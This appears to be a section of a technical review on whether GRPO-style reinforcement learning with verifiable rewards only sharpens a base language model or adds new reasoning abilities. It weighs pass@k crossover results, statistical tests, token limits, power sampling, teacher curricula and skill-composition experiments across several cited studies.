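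## What do experiments show about sharpening and new abilities?

GRPO usually makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but the trained model often solves fewer problems than its base model when both get hundreds of attempts. It loses on a small share of problems, where it keeps giving the same wrong answer, while its success rate rises on most hard problems. Training on a grader's reward improves a model more than sharpening the base model without a grader, especially on harder problems. In the clearest cases of new abilities, training added something from outside, such as solutions from a stronger model.

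### Base models overtake trained ones at large k

The main evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. For mathematics, they mostly used public GRPO-trained checkpoints built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest ones.

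The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in Minerva, a quantitative reasoning benchmark, than its trained version. The code and image experiments showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 in per cent:

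| GRPO steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Pass@1 on the training problems quadrupled while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points, a net loss of 58 problems. Failure to generalise can't explain this loss, because the model trained on these problems. In the softmax model described earlier, a problem's own groups never lower its success probability either. The most likely remaining cause is interference from updates on other problems, though the optimiser and the evaluation sampling settings could also contribute.

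The pattern is not specific to GRPO's objective. Yue and colleagues ran five other algorithms in the same setting, and the resulting models' pass@256 on the held-out problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. The leave-one-out method, which maximises the plain success rate, scored slightly higher than GRPO at both k = 1 and k = 256.

Changing the settings did not remove the crossover. With 32 answers per prompt instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably. Plyusov and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised pass@256, so the evidence is mixed on whether the penalty preserves rare solutions.

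Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On 51 consecutively numbered coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model missed.

By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from *DeepSeek-R1* had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, which shows that pass@k can detect an expansion.

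Some of the base model's rare successes could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. For each model, they took 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model sometimes got right without any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid solution for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. Most of the problems checked were therefore solved with valid reasoning at least once, although the AIME sample is tiny.

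### Do the crossovers hold up statistically?

Two pass@k curves can cross by chance. The estimates at neighbouring values of k use the same answers, so a few lucky samples can put one curve above the other over a long range of k. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tests the difference between the curves with a confidence band covering all values of k at once. It counts a crossover as real only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one.

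Yang applied this test to nine public checkpoints, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. Only one passed, and only narrowly, and none passed after a correction for testing several models. The earlier crossovers could still be real, since Yang used a different set of 1,000 problems and the test can miss a small loss.

The token limit can also change the result. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems:

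| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, not significant |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Significant |

When limits are short, the trained model has an advantage partly because it finishes within them. Removing this part of the advantage made the base model's lead at large k easier to see.

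Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and sampled 128 answers to each, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model once the number of attempts reached somewhere between about 11 and 63. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss.

The most direct evidence on GRPO comes from runs that Yang controlled from start to finish, all beginning from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Three GRPO runs used groups of 4, 8 and 16, and a fourth added a weak KL penalty. On 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts each, all four models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. GRPO's transform of the success rate is almost linear for groups of 4 and more curved for groups of 16, but the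 models fell behind at similar points, which suggests that the transform isn't the cause.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a much smaller replication. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 means the model solved 19 problems instead of 20. Verma cancelled a longer run because of this result, but cautions that it applies only to that training setup.

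The same checkpoint's AIME score in long-reasoning mode, averaged over several random seeds, fell from 45.8% to 22.2%, which is stronger evidence of lost ability. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights, scored 46.7%. Some losses may therefore depend on how training changes the weights rather than on the reward.

### A few lost problems account for the decline

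At large k, pass@k is much more sensitive to losses than to gains. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 5% to 50%, pass@256 hardly changes, because 256 attempts almost always include a success at either rate. But if the rate falls from 5% to zero, pass@256 on that problem falls from nearly 1 to 0. A model can therefore improve on most problems and still have a lower pass@256 overall.

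Yang found this pattern in individual problems. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After long reinforcement learning, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. If the success rate on the second problem had not changed, the probability of 128 failures would have been below one in a million.

Among problems that the base model solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, the success rate on those that remained solvable after training rose by a median factor of 2 to 7, depending on the model. The decline at large k came from the 2% to 3% of base-solved problems whose success rate fell to zero. On these problems, the trained model nearly always finished its response and kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common one. It still failed on most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue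 from.

This is close to sharpening in the strict sense, because the model concentrates on its most common answer even where that answer is wrong. But strict sharpening would do this on every problem, and in Yang's data the model improved on most of the hard problems. Rewarding the model on one problem can apparently strengthen a useful habit on some other problems and a harmful one on a few.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. In its test on 3,000 prompts, models trained with ordinary GRPO consistently lost the ability to solve such problems across random seeds. Training as usual on prompts with enough correct base-model answers, while keeping the policy close to the base model on the others, preserved the rare correct solutions.

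Training length also matters. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training set, with eight answers per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most samples late in training went to problems that it already solved reliably.

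Chen and colleagues argue that the falling average hides real gains. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Some of this change must be luck. A problem with a constant success rate of 1 in 500 has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved at least once in the next 256.

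They also trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the decline grew as the success rate increased. These results indicate which updates do harm, but they don't test GRPO, because its standardised advantages are all zero when every answer in a group is wrong. The gain must have come from lowering the probability of wrong answers, which leaves more probability for alternatives.

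### Sharpening compared with a task reward

If GRPO only sharpened, then sharpening the base model directly should work as well. Mittal and colleagues tested this by training the same models in two ways. One group of runs maximised a grader's reward for correct mathematics answers. The other maximised the base model's own log-probability, with no grader. Both used the leave-one-out method with groups of eight, so the experiment tests pass-or-fail rewards in general and not GRPO's standardisation. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 in per cent, without a KL penalty:

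| Model and benchmark | Base | Sharpened, final | Sharpened, best checkpoint | Task reward, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.2 / 76.3 | 1.9 / 2.7 | 40.9 / 79.5 | 51.5 / 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 / 87.5 | 19.6 / 26.3 | 63.5 / 88.9 | 66.9 / 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 / 45.6 | 12.0 / 23.3 | 35.4 / 60.0 | 40.9 / 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 / 40.0 | 19.9 / 25.6 | 28.5 / 53.3 | 32.2 / 52.2 |
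| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 / 21.1 | 4.9 / 10.0 | 13.6 / 30.0 | 16.6 / 32.2 |

Sharpening helped at first, but performance then collapsed in every case. The target itself caused this by favouring shorter answers, which tend to be more likely because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. When Mittal and colleagues made every answer the same length during training, Qwen2.5-3B finished at 60.0% on MATH-500 instead of 19.6%.

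Training with the task reward gave a higher pass@1 than sharpening in every row, so sharpening alone doesn't account for its gains. At k = 16, however, the best sharpened checkpoint matched or slightly beat the task reward in three of the five rows. Choosing the best checkpoint favours sharpening, but the result suggests that the task reward's main benefit over sharpening was reliability on a single attempt. Mittal and colleagues tested only up to 16 attempts, so their results can't show whether the base model would overtake the trained one at larger k.

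On easier problems, sharpening when answering was also competitive. Beam search, which looks for high-probability answers by keeping several partial answers at once, scored 69.2% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B and no further training, compared with 66.9% for training with the task reward. On AIME 2024, beam search scored 30.0%, barely above the base model and well below the task reward's 40.9%. Likely answers are often correct when the base model is already good at the task, but much less often when it usually fails.

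In this run, adding a weak KL(π‖π_ref) penalty to the task reward raised the AIME 2024 scores further, from 40.9% to 45.3% at k = 1 and from 66.7% to 71.1% at k = 16. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, the unsharpened base model π_ref.

### Is the power distribution a good target?

Earlier work reported large gains, without using any reward, from sampling the power distribution, which is proportional to π_base^α. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that those samplers may not have sampled it at all. One popular method keeps 64 partial answers, weights them by probability and resamples. Within 64 tokens, the weight had concentrated on about 8 partial answers, and the final answers had only six distinct openings among them. A simpler procedure that keeps the most likely partial answers every 64 tokens did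 almost as well, which suggests that the gains came from selecting likely answers.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly, with the log-probability reward and KL(π‖π_base) penalty described earlier. At α = 4, with scores in per cent on MATH500 and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Method | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
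| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary sampling | 73.1 | 35.9 |
| | Low temperature | 75.4 | 35.1 |
| | Trained to the power distribution | 78.4 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | Ordinary sampling | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| | Low temperature | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| | Trained to the power distribution | 43.6 | 29.2 |

The first model made real gains, and the second made small ones. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed to very short answers during training, the same failure Mittal and colleagues saw. These results are evidence against the claim that a model improves more when it matches the power distribution more closely.

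For the same base model, lowering the temperature to 0.25 raised the MATH500 score from 39.0% to 63.1%, and the resampling method reached 70.6%. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 34.5% to 74.4%. The comparison is rough because the prompts, temperatures and length limits differ, but it suggests that much of GRPO's pass@1 gain on MATH500 can be achieved without a grader.

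Mild sharpening can raise pass@k. In Talwar and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sharpening at α = 1.5 raised pass@k at large k, whereas stronger sharpening lowered it. A little sharpening can suppress random slips in long solutions, which makes difficult answers easier to complete. So a rise in pass@k does not prove that training did more than sharpen the model.

### Longer training and rewards for unlikely answers

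Most of the GRPO runs above lasted a few hundred steps. *ProRL* (2025) trained for much longer, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises ProRL's results as showing that the trained model produced solutions that sampling from the base model did not, and improved most where the base model had been weakest. The theory allows this, since resetting the reference policy removes the fixed limit on each prompt's success rate.

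In Yang's independent test, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model was one of the two that did significantly worse than their base model on the 1,060 competition problems. Both findings can hold if long training teaches the model to solve some kinds of problems but makes it worse at a few others. Tu and colleagues also cite evidence of meaningful gains in areas that pretraining covers poorly, such as logic puzzles, when training includes problems from those areas. A competition mathematics benchmark would not show these gains.

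Another approach changes the reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) observes that GRPO rarely reinforces correct solutions with low probability. It attributes this to the optimiser, not the objective, in line with the softmax analysis earlier. To correct it, the paper ranks the answers in each group by probability and reduces the reward for correct answers that are already likely. In a group of eight, a correct answer gets the full reward of 1 if it is the least likely and about 0.78 if it is the most likely. Wrong answers still get 0.

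Tu and colleagues report that this reward, combined with deeper training, improved theorem proving with many attempts, and they count this as evidence of broader abilities. However, they compare two ways of training, and a better pass@k than ordinary GRPO's can come from losing fewer of the base model's solutions. The same limitation applies to other variants that preserve diversity, such as the one for which *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) reports a higher pass@256.

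### Help from a teacher

A problem that the model never solves provides no reward signal, so one option is to supply a solution. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds for five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each round they sampled up to 256 answers per training problem to find the problems that the model could barely solve or not solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then ran standard GRPO on a range of problems that the sampling had shown to be suitably hard.

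Averaged over the five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary training varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B gained 14.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 14.9. Whether GRPO raises or lowers pass@256 thus depends heavily on the model, so any claim based on one model family is weak.

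Across the five models, the number of test problems that stayed unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of the original 538, so they must have failed on 38 problems that had previously been solved. Luck alone would move about as many problems in each direction, so the net gain of 188 is much too large to be sampling noise.

Some of the gain in benchmark scores could come from models learning to finish or format their answers, which would count as solving new problems. Before training, a model distilled from *DeepSeek-R1* solved only 15.2% of MATH500 in one attempt, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A score that low for a model built for long reasoning suggests that the evaluation cut off many of its answers or failed to read them.

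Even if the gain is entirely in reasoning, part of it comes from the teacher. The experiment is good evidence that GRPO can turn a few supplied solutions into broader success, but weak evidence that it can find such solutions on its own.

### Building new skills from old ones

A model could also acquire new abilities by combining skills it already has. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on and used tree shapes it had not seen in training. It learned balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable on trees that lean to the right. This is evidence that the model reused existing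 skills in new combinations, although the underlying skill is simple arithmetic.

*Composition-RL* (2026) links mathematics problems so that the solution to one supplies a value for the next. Models that trained on pairs were then tested on chains of three. Their average accuracy was much higher than that of models trained on the original separate problems:

| Model size | Trained on separate problems | Trained with pairs |
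|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Greater reliability on familiar steps could produce most of these gains without a new kind of reasoning. If the three links succeed independently and at equal rates, the 4B model's improvement corresponds to a rise from 74% to 89% per link. The result is therefore compatible with both sharpening and composition.

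*Select and Improve* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills, using small algebra problems over a finite field. One model's supervised training included some problems with two linked parts, while the other's covered only the separate skills. Both models then went through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The second model did not improve, even though it had each skill. This conflicts with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills.

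The sampling limit could explain the difference. A model that has never linked two problems may almost never produce a correct chain, so its groups contain no success to reinforce. With a few examples of linking, it succeeds often enough for training to start. If so, GRPO can extend composition to longer chains, but only if the model occasionally produces a correct combination.

### How far to trust pass@k

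A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would hit the right one 23% of the time and 1,024 guesses 64% of the time. A model that can narrow down the possibilities would do better. A model with more varied answers is also more likely to guess correctly, because repeating the same wrong answer doesn't help. Part of the base model's lead at large k on AIME may therefore be luck. Lucky guessing can't explain the similar results on code, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

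Stricter measures count an attempt only if its reasoning is valid and its answer is correct. Tu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning often shows larger gains on these measures than on answers alone. They note that a written solution need not reflect the computation that produced the answer, so even these measures describe only behaviour, not its cause. They also warn that a benchmark may have leaked into a model's training data, in which case success reflects memorisation.

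Sampling settings matter too. Yue et al. and Yang both sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. A solution might depend on choosing the less likely of two tokens. If the model gives that token 16%, the temperature lowers this to 5.9% and top-p keeps the token. If training has reduced its probability to 14%, the temperature lowers this to 4.6% and top-p removes the token. The solution then has a probability of zero at any k, although the model barely changed.

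Yue and colleagues partly checked for this by raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost variety explains only part of the decline.

The evidence also comes from fairly small models, mostly between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and from short training runs on mathematics. Results from frontier models don't fill this gap. When such a model produces a computer-checked proof of an open problem, the proof shows that the whole system can do something new, but pretraining, supervised data, other reinforcement learning methods, tools and large-scale search may all have contributed. Isolating GRPO's contribution would take a comparison like Yang's, with the same starting model, matched numbers of attempts and only the training method changed.
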